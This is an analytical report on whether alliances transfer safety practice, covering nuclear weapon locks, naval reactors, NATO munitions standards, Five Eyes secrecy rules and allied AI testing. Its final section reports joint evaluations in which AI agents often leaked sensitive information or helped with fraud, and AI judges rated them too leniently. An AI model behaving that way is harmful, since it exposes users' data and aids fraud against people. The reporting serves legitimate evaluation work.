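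American admirals took a similar view. The US Navy's missile submarines also had no coded locks until the 1990s, so British submariners were following the practice of the American service they knew best. By 2007, however, Britain differed from the United States, Russia and France, where officers needed a code from the head of government, according to AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007). The British ministry said its safeguards were adequate.

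British commanders thought a PAL might stop them from using a weapon when they needed it, and they didn't believe their own officers posed the danger it was meant to prevent. One-point safety, by contrast, reduced the risk of an accident without making a bomb any harder to use in war. Ignorance can't explain the British decision against PALs, because the lock was simple, the Americans were willing to share it, and British crews already handled weapons that had one.

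### Covert help for France

France had to build its first bombs without American help, and for much of the 1960s Washington tried to slow its programme. President Nixon changed this policy. In *The Covert French Connection* (1989), the Princeton political scientist Richard Ullman revealed that American officials had secretly helped the French nuclear programme since the early 1970s, including with weapon safety. He relied heavily on interviews with people he could not name, but declassified American documents have since confirmed much of his account. They show that Nixon approved cooperation on nuclear safety in 1971.

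American law still restricted what officials could tell France about warhead design, so the officials used a method called "negative guidance". French scientists described their plans, and the Americans indicated whether the approach was right. This worked because the French already knew enough to ask good questions, which fits Ding's argument about complex safety technology.

American help to France went beyond safety. Ullman reported that the Americans also gave advice on missiles and on making warheads smaller, which let France put several on one missile. An opponent of the French programme could fairly say that the safety talks had helped lead to more capable weapons. France was an ally, so Washington could accept this more easily than it could have with China.

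France also adopted codes, while Britain, with far closer ties to the American laboratories, did not. It is unclear how much of the French system came from American advice. French leaders had their own strong reasons to want tight control. In April 1961, rebel generals seized Algiers while France was preparing a nuclear test in the Algerian desert, and France detonated the device on 25 April as the revolt was collapsing. The revolt probably left French leaders needing less persuasion that an officer might disobey.

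### An American reactor in a British submarine

Britain's first nuclear-powered submarine, HMS *Dreadnought*, used a complete American reactor. The 1958 agreement provided for the sale of one propulsion plant, with its fuel and the information needed to run it. Westinghouse built the reactor, and Rolls-Royce worked with the company to learn how to make its own. *Dreadnought* entered service in 1963, and HMS *Valiant* followed three years later with a reactor built in Britain.

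The purchase gave British engineers a proven design and, just as importantly, people to ask about it. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the American programme, was famous for personally interviewing officers who wanted to operate his reactors and for making one office responsible for a reactor from design to disposal. The US Navy says it has never had a reactor accident. But Rickover saw the sale as a one-off and expected Britain to design its later reactors itself.

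British submarines seem to have fallen behind on safety in some respects. In 2009 the Defence Ministry's own nuclear safety regulator warned that British reactors fell well short of good practice in coping with a loss of coolant, which can let the fuel overheat. Two years later, the government chose a new reactor for its next missile submarines, with a design that drew on an American one, and ministers gave better safety as one of their reasons. Britain therefore received more safety knowledge from the United States about half a century after the first reactor. One sale evidently hadn't kept British practice up to date, though cost and changing standards also contributed to the delay.

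### What Australia must do before it gets submarines

AUKUS puts much more formal weight on safety than the 1958 agreement did, and makes Australia's access to nuclear-powered submarines depend partly on it. Australia has only one operating nuclear reactor, a research reactor in Sydney, and has never run a nuclear-powered ship. The partners therefore agreed that it must first be able to own, operate, maintain and regulate the submarines safely. The American law authorizing the sale, passed in December 2023, requires the president to certify, at least 270 days before the first transfer, that Australia can host and operate them.

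Australians are also learning by working alongside Americans, which the 1958 experience suggests is at least as useful. The first Australian officers graduated from the US Navy's nuclear school in 2023 and then served in American submarines. In 2024 Australian sailors helped maintain USS *Hawaii* at HMAS Stirling, a naval base near Perth. American and British submarines are due to rotate through the base regularly from 2027, several years before Australia gets its own.

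In 2024 Australia's parliament passed the Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Act, which created a regulator that began work in November 2025. The Act requires a licence for regulated work on a naval reactor, its waste or the facilities that support it. It also sets up special zones at HMAS Stirling and at the Osborne shipyard in Adelaide. Inspectors can enter sites, demand information and order unsafe work to stop, and organizations that break the rules may face civil or criminal penalties.

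The main criticism is that the regulator answers to the defence minister, who is also responsible for getting the submarines into service. The regulator is legally separate from the navy and the Defence Department, but the minister can give it directions in a national-security emergency. Australia's civilian radiation regulator answers to the health minister. During the debate on the bill, the Greens and other critics argued that putting both roles in one portfolio was a conflict of interest. An inspector who finds a serious fault just before a submarine enters service may come under considerable pressure.

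Separating the safety regulator further from the submarine program might not make the submarines safer. In the United States, the office that develops naval reactors also regulates their safety, and it has an excellent record. But that office has built up expertise over decades, and its director normally serves for eight years, which makes him harder for a minister or admiral to push aside. Australia can't copy this in a few years, so an outside check is probably worth more there. Australia's regulator will also depend heavily on the United States and Britain, because the reactors will arrive sealed and those countries hold the design information that an inspector would need to challenge their advice.

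Critics of the transfer conditions point out that safety is only one of them. The president must also certify that the sale won't weaken America's own undersea forces. In recent years American yards have built only a little over one Virginia-class submarine a year, about half the rate the US Navy says it needs to meet its own needs and supply Australia. Australia could therefore meet every safety requirement and still be refused. Conversely, a president who wanted the deal to succeed could be lenient in judging whether Australia was ready.

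A 2024 agreement among the three countries also requires Australia to cover its partners' liability for nuclear risks from the submarines, much as Britain accepted liability for the American reactor in 1958. In principle, a supplier that won't pay for an accident has less reason to check the recipient carefully. But the US Navy still has a strong reason to care, because its submarines visit ports around the world and a reactor accident in Australia could lead other governments to turn them away.

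These rules haven't yet had a real test, and Australia's regulator has not had to decide whether the navy may operate its own reactor. The older cases are better evidence of which practices recipients keep, because more time has passed.

| Practice | Did it pass? | What best explains the result |
|---|---|---|
| One-point-safe warheads in Britain | Yes, by the early 1960s | British designers wanted them and could test them in Nevada |
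| A broad review of weapon safety in Britain | Yes, within two years | The American report was public and concerned similar weapons |
| PALs on American weapons with allied forces | Yes, because Washington required them | The United States still owned the weapons |
| PALs on British weapons | No | Commanders trusted their officers and feared losing the ability to retaliate |
| Codes on French weapons | France adopted them, but the American contribution is unclear | French leaders wanted central control |
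| Naval reactor safety in Britain | At first, with a further improvement about 50 years later | One purchase did not keep British practice up to date |
| Naval reactor safety in Australia | Training and laws are in place, but largely untested | Australia must show that it is ready before it receives a submarine |

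## Do common standards make allies safer? NATO and the Five Eyes

Few allies receive warhead designs or naval reactors, but most share rules on subjects ranging from artillery shells to who may read secret papers. NATO has written more than a thousand such rules but can't make its members follow them. The Five Eyes' rules mostly concern secrecy, and the United States has sometimes enforced its wishes by cutting off a partner.

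### How NATO makes a standard

Under the NATO Standardization Office's directive, any interested party can propose a standard. The proposer has to explain the need and its urgency and suggest a solution. The allies then decide whether the need is real and whether they can spare the staff. If a NATO summit orders work on a standard, the allies can't reject the task, but they decide how to do it.

A working group first looks for a suitable civilian or national standard that NATO could adopt. If there is none, it tries to modify an existing NATO standard or to write one jointly with a civilian standards body. It drafts a new one only as a last resort. In June 2026, Major General Dominique Luzeaux, a NATO official, said the alliance had long been known for having "too many" standards that took too long to implement, according to Defense One's *NATO has 'changed a lot' in four years, transformation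 leader says* (2026).

The finished draft goes to the allies for ratification. An ally can ratify it and implement it now or later, with or without reservations. It can also refuse to ratify, or not take part. The committee in charge decides beforehand how much support the standard needs. If the standard gets that support and nobody objects, the allies have ten more working days to object before NATO issues it. Allies can change their replies at any time afterwards.

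Each country then writes the standard into its own regulations, training or purchasing contracts. It also judges its own progress and reports it to NATO. The directive includes suggested questions for this self-assessment, such as whether anyone has tested the result, but it doesn't provide for inspectors to check each country's report.

NATO uses a STANAG only for rules that help forces work together. It puts other useful technical practices in a standardization recommendation, which no ally has to implement. This is a weakness for safety, because a rule that only made each country's own equipment safer would be just a recommendation. Ammunition safety qualifies for a STANAG largely because allies store, carry and fire one another's ammunition.

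### How well allies comply

The NATO Standardization Office's *List of Current NATO Standards*, a public extract from NATO's database, contained 1,054 agreements and recommendations in November 2020. The full number was somewhat higher because the list left out documents too sensitive for a public website.

There seems to be no public audit of how many of these standards each ally follows. The Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO* says that nations "try to implement" the important ones according to their own priorities. In October 2024 NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, announced an initiative partly to raise the implementation rate, which suggests that the rate was not high.

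Artillery is the best-documented failure of common standards. Admiral Rob Bauer, then head of NATO's military committee, told Reuters that 14 members had reserved the right to deviate from the standard for 155 mm shells, so there were 14 different types. He thought governments were protecting their own arms makers, and compared the business to selling printers cheaply and profiting from the ink.

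The war in Ukraine showed that this was a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Allies sent Ukraine several types of gun, and shells, fuzes, propellant charges and primers from different countries, and the parts got mixed up in its supply chain. Ukrainian gunners sent photographs to NATO and national headquarters to ask which combinations they could fire, and often nobody knew. Osman Tasman, a former NATO adviser on land armaments, writes in European Security & Defence's *The NATO ammunition interchangeability challenge in the land domain* (2026) that five large producers alone accounted for more than 60,000 theoretical combinations.

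A round that fits the gun may still burst the barrel, arm its fuze too early or miss the target. NATO standards for some ammunition cover all these dangers, but others specify only the size and shape. A common calibre can even create a hazard, because it lets a soldier use a combination of gun and ammunition that nobody has tested.

NATO does much better with small-arms ammunition. Two regional centres, in Britain and the United States, and certified national laboratories test each design in the same way. A design that passes gets a number and a symbol that manufacturers usually print on the crates. The manufacturer must then submit a sample every year, or whenever production resumes, to show that quality hasn't slipped. A NATO purchasing partnership buys standard small-arms ammunition only if it has passed, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to take part.

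Nothing similar exists for artillery shells. Testing them is expensive, open-air results are hard to repeat, and nobody has agreed on a reference gun. Countries run their own trials and report the results to NATO, which compiles them. But the compilation that Tasman describes had nothing on systems fielded after the mid-1990s, and countries often repeated one another's tests because their laws didn't recognize foreign results. NATO had planned a new digital edition for the end of 2025.

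### Bombs that burn instead of exploding

The work on safer munitions goes back to a series of fires on American aircraft carriers. On 29 July 1967 an electrical fault fired a rocket across the flight deck of USS *Forrestal*, off Vietnam. It hit a parked aircraft, and burning fuel spread beneath others loaded with bombs. Some of the bombs were old and withstood heat poorly. The first exploded about a minute and a half after the fire began and killed many of the men fighting it. In all, 134 people died. Another fire, on USS *Enterprise* in 1969, killed 28.

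A bomb in a fire is dangerous because its case is sealed. The explosive breaks down as it heats up, and the trapped gas builds pressure, which speeds up the reaction until the bomb bursts or detonates. To make the bomb burn instead, engineers can use an explosive that is harder to set off, often one held in a rubbery plastic, and a case that opens before the pressure gets too high. Munitions protected this way are called insensitive munitions.

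STANAG 4439 sets NATO's policy on insensitive munitions, which are designed to be hard to set off by accident. A companion document explains how to assess a design. Engineers expose the munition to six threats and rate its reaction on a six-step scale, from full detonation to no reaction.

| Threat | What it represents | Worst reaction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast heating | A pool of burning fuel around the munition | Burning |
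| Slow heating | A fire in the next compartment | Burning |
| Bullet impact | Heavy machine-gun fire | Burning |
| Fragment impact | High-speed steel from a nearby explosion | Burning |
| Sympathetic reaction | An identical munition detonating beside it | Explosion |
| Shaped-charge jet | A hit from an anti-tank weapon | Explosion |

Here, "explosion" means only that the case bursts under pressure and throws out pieces, which can still kill people nearby, but the contents don't detonate. "Burning" means that no piece flies more than about 15 metres with enough energy to be dangerous. These limits reflect what engineers can achieve, since few explosives will merely burn when the jet from an anti-tank warhead goes through them.

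Some of the test procedures are public. NATO's *Fast Heating Munition Test Procedures* describes how to test a weapon in a fuel fire, and participating countries agree not to depart from it without consulting NATO. Publishing it resembles the American disclosure in the 1960s of the principle behind coded locks, because the document specifies what a safe bomb must survive but not how to build one.

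Some allies also set up a centre to help with designing safer munitions, now called the Munitions Safety Information Analysis Center (MSIAC). NATO dates the centre to 1991 and calls it a direct response to deadly incidents involving allied bombs and missiles, though it was already working on a smaller scale before then. MSIAC's *Reflection on 25 Years Supporting the Munition Safety Community* records that the first technical question arrived in October 1989 and that the centre has since answered more than 2,600, or roughly a hundred a year. It took its present name in 2004, when it expanded from insensitive munitions to safety over a weapon's whole life.

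Countries can join the centre without belonging to NATO. Australia was among the ten early members after the NATO Council made a special exception, according to *NATO Insensitive Munitions Information Center (NIMIC) formed*. The online encyclopedia entry *Munitions Safety Information Analysis Center* adds that Switzerland joined in 2022. Larger countries such as France, Britain and the United States originally paid two shares of the budget, and other members paid one. In return, their governments and approved contractors get the centre's help free.

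Even so, many allies have stayed out. The centre had 12 members after Germany joined in September 2005, according to MSIAC, while NATO had 26. Poland joined only in 2017. Membership offered knowledge about safe munitions at a modest price, but more than half the alliance had not joined, perhaps because countries that import most of their weapons expect the manufacturer to deal with safety.

### How many munitions meet the standard, and does it prevent accidents?

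NATO circulated the first edition of STANAG 4439 for ratification in 1995, and members ratified the latest version of the assessment guidance in 2018. *Official References*, from IMEMG, an association of European munitions makers, says that industrialized countries are "gradually adopting" matching policies. These policies change stockpiles slowly, because munitions can stay in storage for decades and governments mostly apply the new requirements when they buy new munitions. American law requires insensitive munitions only "to the extent practicable", which can allow weapons that fail some of the tests.

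No government seems to publish the share of its stockpile that passes all six tests. This is understandable, since the figure would help an enemy choose targets, but outsiders therefore can't tell how much the standard has changed what governments stockpile.

Countries that try to comply can also miss requirements. MSIAC's *Changes to NATO IM Policy and Full-Scale Testing Documents* explains that NATO revised its general policy and its individual test procedures separately, and the two became inconsistent. Testers often overlooked new requirements because the documents they used didn't mention them. Working groups have since revised several of the procedures.

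The accident record is encouraging, but it provides little evidence of the standard's effect. No American carrier has had an explosion as deadly as the one on *Enterprise* in 1969. But after the fires, the US Navy gave its crews better firefighting training, improved the foam systems on its decks, and coated bombs to slow their heating. All of this began well before NATO issued STANAG 4439, so the standard can't have caused the first 25 years of improvement.

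A better test would compare accidents in countries that adopted the standard early with accidents in similar countries that adopted it late. No public study seems to have done this. Serious munitions fires are also so rare that a country could see no difference for decades, whether or not it adopted the standard. The case for the standard therefore rests mainly on the physical tests. These are good evidence that a bomb which passes is less likely to kill people fighting a fire around it, but they can't show how many lives NATO has saved by getting its members to use the same tests.

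### Australia loses American secrets

The Five Eyes worried instead about allies leaking secrets. By late 1947, leaks in Australia had made British and American intelligence agencies unwilling to keep sharing information with it, according to the National Archives of Australia's *History of Australian intelligence and security*. Soviet messages decrypted by the American Venona project indicated that someone in Australia's Department of External Affairs was passing British secrets to Moscow.

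Percy Sillitoe, the head of the British security service MI5, flew to Canberra to warn the prime minister, Ben Chifley, but gave him only vague details. According to Labour History Canberra's *Venona and the banning of the Communist Party of Australia*, Chifley's officials found the missing file and saw nothing incriminating in it, which left him understandably sceptical. Britain then had to get American permission to tell him and two of his ministers about the decrypted messages.

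On 20 May 1948 the United States stopped sending classified information to Australia. According to a record in the Truman Library, Sir Frederick Shedden, the head of Australia's defence department, complained to American officials that the ban had blocked the training of Australian scientists in Britain for a joint rocket range. British rocket research presumably contained too much American information for Britain to teach it freely. Some of that training may well have covered the safe handling of rockets, in which case the ban upheld a security standard but somewhat reduced safety.

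Chifley founded the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) on 16 March 1949, less than ten months after the ban began. Overland, an Australian magazine, says he agreed to it reluctantly under American and British pressure, and that its first purpose was to find the source of the leaks. MI5 helped set up ASIO and served as its model.

This is a fairly clear case of a partner changing its institutions to regain access. Australia wanted American rocket technology, Chifley could create the new service without legislation, and Australia's British advisers knew what would satisfy Washington. But the change was meant to deal with spies, and nothing in the bargain required Australia to store rockets more safely.

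### Britain starts asking questions

In 1948 the British government began removing Communists and fascists from secret work, mainly by checking names against MI5's files. These checks did not catch Klaus Fuchs, whom MI5 had cleared more than once. He confessed to spying in early 1950, and officials then considered positive vetting, in which investigators look for information not already on file by researching a person's background and interviewing people who know them.

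The Americans pressed for the stricter method, and a second scandal helped them. Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist at the Harwell research centre, disappeared to the Soviet Union in September 1950. Two months later the MP Somerset de Chair urged the prime minister, Clement Attlee, to propose joint security arrangements with the United States and Canada, because the two cases had strained relations with Washington (Hansard, 1950). The three countries discussed common standards in 1951. Holmes (2016) treats this "Tripartite proposal" as a stage in the British reform. Britain began positive vetting in 1951 and announced it in 1952.

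American pressure was probably an important cause of Britain's tighter security checks, but not the only one. Two British diplomats, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, fled to Moscow in May 1951, and any government would have wanted tighter checks after that. The American threat was also less severe than the one Australia had faced. *What's the context* (2020), published on the British government's History of Government blog, concludes that the Fuchs case froze the talks but did not change the fundamentals of atomic cooperation.

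It is hard to tell how much positive vetting reduced spying, because nobody knows who would have got a secret job without it. An ally can adopt the procedure its partner wants and still leak the partner's secrets. Geoffrey Prime passed positive vetting and then spied for the Soviet Union from inside Britain's signals-intelligence agency in the 1970s.

### New Zealand keeps its ban

In 1984, New Zealand elected a Labour government that barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from its ports. The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny whether a ship carried nuclear weapons, so it couldn't offer the assurance New Zealand wanted. When New Zealand refused a visit by the destroyer USS *Buchanan* in early 1985, the United States suspended its defence commitment and restricted military and intelligence cooperation. New Zealand's parliament still wrote the ban into law two years later.

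The sanctions lasted more than 25 years, according to ADST, an American archive of interviews with diplomats. In 1987 New Zealand's defence ministry called practical cooperation "the life blood of any defence relationship". *New Zealand Defence Policy Under Labour* (Jennings, 1987), a thesis that opens with that line, has a long chapter on what the armed forces lost because of the split. An opinion piece in The Canberra Times, *New Zealand's Five Eyes hesitance is naive at best, dangerous at worst*, estimates that the United States was then supplying about 75% of the intelligence the five countries shared.

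The same piece says that Washington "severed" intelligence ties, which seems too strong. According to *Nuclear-free New Zealand*, an entry in Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia, New Zealand's signals-intelligence agency stayed in the Five Eyes network and opened a new interception station at Waihopai in 1989. The Americans had reason not to push it out completely, because New Zealand's stations collected signals from a region where the United States had few stations of its own.

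The punishment was partial, and New Zealand's policy was popular with voters who did not feel threatened by Soviet missiles. Giving in would have meant publicly reversing an election promise, which is much harder than setting up a security service. The United States changed its practice instead, taking nuclear weapons off its surface ships in the early 1990s, and an American warship visited New Zealand again in 2016. The International Churchill Society notes that New Zealand spent 25 years rebuilding the relationship but kept its anti-nuclear law in force.

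### The third-party rule

Members of the Five Eyes still may not pass on intelligence without the supplier's consent, the rule that complicated Sillitoe's visit to Canberra. Suppliers worry that a careless reader will reveal an agent's name or let an enemy learn which of its own codes have been broken. Without the rule, they would probably share much less.

But someone who needs a warning may not get it in time. Suppose American intelligence learns that a faulty fuze caused an explosion at a Russian ammunition depot, and Britain knows that Poland has the same fuzes in old Soviet stock. Britain can't warn Poland until Washington agrees. If the report also draws on Canadian and Australian intelligence, Britain may need consent from all three countries. Agencies often avoid this problem by writing a shorter version that leaves out the source, but someone has to realize that the information matters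 to an outsider and then write it.

In Australia, the rule delayed a security warning, and therefore Chifley's search for the spies who were stealing the secrets the rule was meant to protect.

The rule can also hide misconduct. Binyam Mohamed, a British resident, said he had been tortured in American custody. The British government tried to stop its courts from publishing a summary of what American officials had told MI5 about his treatment, arguing that publication would break the rule and that the United States might then share less. The Court of Appeal ordered publication in 2010, after an American court had already made similar findings public. A government could use the same argument to suppress an ally's report of a serious accident.

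NATO has a milder version of this problem. All the allies must approve the release of any extract from a NATO publication for use outside the alliance. Manufacturers also often own the technical data on a shell and don't want competitors to see it. The published fire test avoids both difficulties because anyone can use it without permission and it reveals nothing about a particular weapon.

### Why some standards stick

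Allies seem most willing to follow a safety standard when they share the hazard. A bomb that explodes on a crowded deck or in a joint depot kills people no matter which country made it. By contrast, a government that buys nonstandard artillery shells protects jobs at home, while most of the inconvenience falls on any ally that has to borrow the shells in a war.

Published tests help because a buyer doesn't have to trust the seller's judgement. They work best when a seller loses sales by failing them, as with the NATO partnership that refuses to buy small-arms ammunition that hasn't passed qualification tests. Artillery shells have neither an accepted common test nor a common buyer, and the standard for them has worked much less well.

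A threat to withhold technology can work faster than either, but only if the recipient wants the technology more than it dislikes the condition. This was true of Australia in 1948 but not of New Zealand in 1985. Carrying out the threat must also harm the supplier less than giving way would, which helps to explain why Washington left New Zealand in the signals network.

The United States has mostly used such threats to protect secrets or its own military policy. A leak in Canberra exposed American information, but a fire in an Australian depot would mainly have hurt Australians. The coded locks on American bombs in Europe protected the United States too, because a misused bomb could have drawn it into a nuclear war. Allies may therefore be able to count on a supplier to enforce safety as firmly as secrecy only where an accident would also hurt the supplier.

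## Does allied cooperation on AI pass on safety practice?

By late 2026 allies were sharing AI mainly through NATO, AUKUS, the Five Eyes and an international network of government testing institutes. Most of the visible results are principles, trials and guidance. Governments can announce these easily, so a better test is whether a partner has done anything differently because of them. The clearest example so far is a small one from 2024, when American, British and Singaporean testers compared their results on the same AI model and found that technical settings had been lowering Singapore's score.

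### NATO's principles and its overdue certification standard

In October 2021 NATO adopted an AI strategy with six principles for responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Reliability and governability come closest to safety standards. Reliability means an AI system has a well-defined use, and its owners test its safety and robustness in that use throughout its life. Governability means people can notice when the system does something unintended and switch it off.

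The allies committed themselves to all six principles, but as a baseline that each country can apply through its own procedures. The principles are also very general, so two air forces could both promise reliable target recognition while one accepts an error in every hundred images and the other in every ten thousand.

NATO created its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022 to turn the principles into practical tools. The board's main task was a certification standard for responsible AI, which it started work on in February 2023. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the deadline. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology*, a page updated on 30 November 2026, includes the start of this work but not its completion. NATO may have finished the standard without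 announcing it, but companies across the alliance are supposed to use it and would need to see it first.

Even a finished standard would bind only NATO's own bodies. The board's founding document requires them to comply with it "once issued" but lets allies adopt the board's work on a "voluntary basis". The document also calls for a process standard, which would probably cover how a team develops and checks a system without setting a maximum error rate. Meanwhile, project owners inside NATO periodically assess themselves. The board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

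NATO has more power over its shared networks. Its digital strategy of January 2026 is generally only advice for member countries, but NATO makes it mandatory for any country that joins the networks for NATO-led operations. This requirement is mainly an interoperability standard, meant to let forces work together from the start. The strategy calls for wider and faster use of AI "with consideration for" the six principles, so a country must think about safety but doesn't have to reach any particular level of it. Its listed measures of progress include gains in effectiveness from AI and the integration of security controls, but not accidents or errors.

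| NATO measure | Who has to follow it | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Six principles | Allies and NATO bodies, largely through their own checks | Adopted in 2021 |
| Certification standard | NATO bodies once it exists; optional for allies | Due in 2023, with no completion in NATO's public timeline |
| Digital strategy | Countries that join NATO's operational networks | Adopted in January 2026 |

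NATO has made more progress on places to test AI. In its revised strategy of July 2024, it promised assessment templates and the main elements of an alliance-wide testing system. It planned to use the test centres of its technology accelerator, DIANA, which then had 182 in 28 countries. In March 2026 a NATO range in Latvia began its first campaign of tests on uncrewed systems. Shared test sites could help allies as the Nevada Test Site helped British bomb designers. But the British had a specific requirement to test against, one-point safety, and NATO's AI principles don't yet contain anything so definite.

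### Buying the same system

NATO has been much quicker to buy AI than to certify it. Its communications agency completed the purchase of a version of Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines data, including drone video, and uses AI to help commanders make decisions. The allies agreed to buy it without competing bids, and the purchase took only six months, one of the fastest in NATO's history. Maven was already active in nine NATO countries, according to Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*. Poland signed its own contract for Maven in November 2026, according to Adamowski's *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026).

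NATO bought Maven more than a year after the certification standard was due. It may still have checked the system, because its 2021 strategy also commits it to assess the risks of an AI system before deploying it.

Sharing a system could improve safety because Palantir can correct a fault for every customer once one of them finds it. But a fault can also mislead several headquarters at once. If Maven mistakes a type of civilian truck for a missile launcher, Polish and NATO officers who compare their screens may see the same result and trust the mistake more. Separate systems would be more likely to give different results and prompt somebody to look again.

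Training is a better opportunity to pass on careful habits. In August 2025, selected staff at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, learned to use Maven so that they could include it in the exercises they run, according to the centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025). These exercises would teach more about safety if Maven sometimes gave wrong answers and officers had to spot them.

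### AUKUS trials and a new partnership with Britain

The AUKUS partners work more closely together on the technology itself. In April 2023, at Upavon in southern England, they used a group of uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles to find and track military targets. The three countries exchanged AI models and retrained some of them while the aircraft were in flight. Later that year, in South Australia, they tested how well robotic ground vehicles withstood electronic, laser and satellite-navigation attacks.

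Trials of this kind can pass on tacit knowledge about safety. A vehicle that loses track of its position might drive into friendly troops, and engineers who watch a partner's vehicle get lost can learn what to look for in their own. Retraining a model in flight is a harder problem, because the tests it passed before take-off no longer fully apply. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the three countries now judge reliability in the same way. A shared method would have to specify the conditions of each test, the number of attempts, and the failure rate that should keep a vehicle out of service.

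The more recent work is mostly about weapons and equipment. In September 2026 a 12-metre British undersea drone called Excalibur fired a heavyweight torpedo developed jointly by the United States and Australia. Neither Britain nor the United States had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel before. Shephard's *Five years on* reports that the first "signature project" of the second pillar, payloads for undersea drones, is due to deliver from 2027, and that the governments have not announced what comes next. The firing is good evidence that the partners' equipment works together, but one successful shot gives little indication of how often the system would fail.

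In a December 2026 brief for ASPI, Barros warns that successful trials don't by themselves equip forces. He wants the partners to start from a shared military problem and agree on what a solution must do. They would then measure how well the solution meets those requirements and how long it takes to reach its first users. Agreed requirements could improve safety considerably if they included a maximum failure rate. But measuring delivery time could undermine that benefit, since a late team has a reason to cut its testing short.

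On 22 September 2026 Britain announced the start of work on a separate partnership with the United States on military AI and autonomy. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) names the organizations involved as the British Defence Ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the US Department of War's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. They are to speed up the delivery of "trusted, interoperable capabilities", including ways to detect threats to sea lanes and airspace. "Trusted" could mean a serious programme of joint testing or very little, and the partnership is too new to judge by its results. The White House's request to keep new models from the AISI became public two days later, so closer military ties evidently didn't guarantee access for safety testers.

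### Five Eyes advice on AI

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes have mostly shared advice on keeping AI secure. In November 2023 Britain and the United States led the writing of guidelines for developing AI systems securely, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. In April 2024 agencies from all five countries published advice for organizations that run AI systems made by others. They recommended checking that nobody had altered a model before installing it, limiting who could access it, and guarding it against theft.

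These are largely security standards. They improve safety when the danger comes from tampering, but do much less about an unaltered model that behaves badly. Publishing the advice avoids the third-party rule, but companies are free to ignore it.

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes countries' agencies jointly warned that frontier models would transform cyberattacks within months. They urged Western companies to "act now" and to use AI in their own defences (Berger 2026, *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*). The timing was awkward because the American ban on foreign users was ten days old and two of the strongest models were unavailable to companies in all five countries.

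The *Financial Times*, which Berger quotes, complained that the statement was "de facto outlining an arms race between targets and adversaries" without explaining what governments were doing to help. That seems a fair criticism of the statement, although the agencies were right that defenders who ignore AI will probably fall behind attackers who use it. A warning helps only organizations with the staff and money to act on it.

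### Testing models together

Government testing institutes come closest to sharing safety practice directly. Their international network dates from November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya and Singapore have no mutual-defence treaty with the United States, so a country doesn't need to be a military ally to join.

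In the network's first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that two of the three tests were probably too easy to tell the best models apart, but the aim was to compare the testers' methods. One test used school maths problems. Another used questions about short texts, including some that the text could not answer, to see whether the model would make up an answer.

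| Institute | Maths problems | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% at first) | 77.5% |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% |

The institutes all used a similar approach to the maths problems, so the gap of more than five points in their first results was surprising. They exchanged code, read through the model's answers together and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer and how much text they allowed the model for its reasoning. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points.

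In this case, sharing clearly changed a partner's result because the partners worked on the details together. A mistake in a school maths test is harmless, but the same kind of mistake in a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons could make a dangerous model look safe.

The reading scores, by contrast, differed because the American team gave the model detailed instructions and had it reason before answering, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. None of the teams had made a mistake. The American score was closer to what the model could do with skilled help, and the other two were closer to what it did without much help. A government that wants to know the worst a model could do needs a result like the American one, but a government deciding whether the model suits ordinary office work may prefer results like the other two.

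Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. It tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one part tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. It covered nine languages and about 1,500 tasks, and France and Kenya contributed some of them.

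In English, the agents behaved safely in only about 40% of cases. The better of the two models reached 57% in its best language, and the other reached 35%. The highest scores for ordinary conversation in an earlier exercise were around 99%, but that exercise used different models and subjects, so the comparison is rough. The institutes also tried using AI models to judge the agents' behaviour. These judges disagreed with human reviewers in 23% to 28% of cases and were too lenient in most languages. Members learned this because speakers of each language had checked the answers, which would have been much harder for one country to arrange.

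In the other part of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on hacking tasks. The models ran into faults in the test software on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. More capable models would probably have worked around the faults, but the tests may have underestimated these two models' abilities.

The United States helped lead the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the second or third. It remains a member of the network, whose first agreed guidance builds on a document from NIST, the American standards agency. Partners have therefore received American testing practice in writing but seem to have had fewer chances to learn it by working with American testers.

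### What the network has agreed so far

In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name may reflect less political interest in safety, but it fairly accurately describes the earlier exercises, which were already mostly about how to measure things.

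NAAIMES then published its guidance in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside testers on choosing existing tests, running them and finding errors. It settles part of the problem with the reading scores by advising testers to always mark answers in the same way, while allowing them to give models different instructions to find out the best each can do. The results on lenient AI judges support its recommendation to check automatic marking against human judgement.

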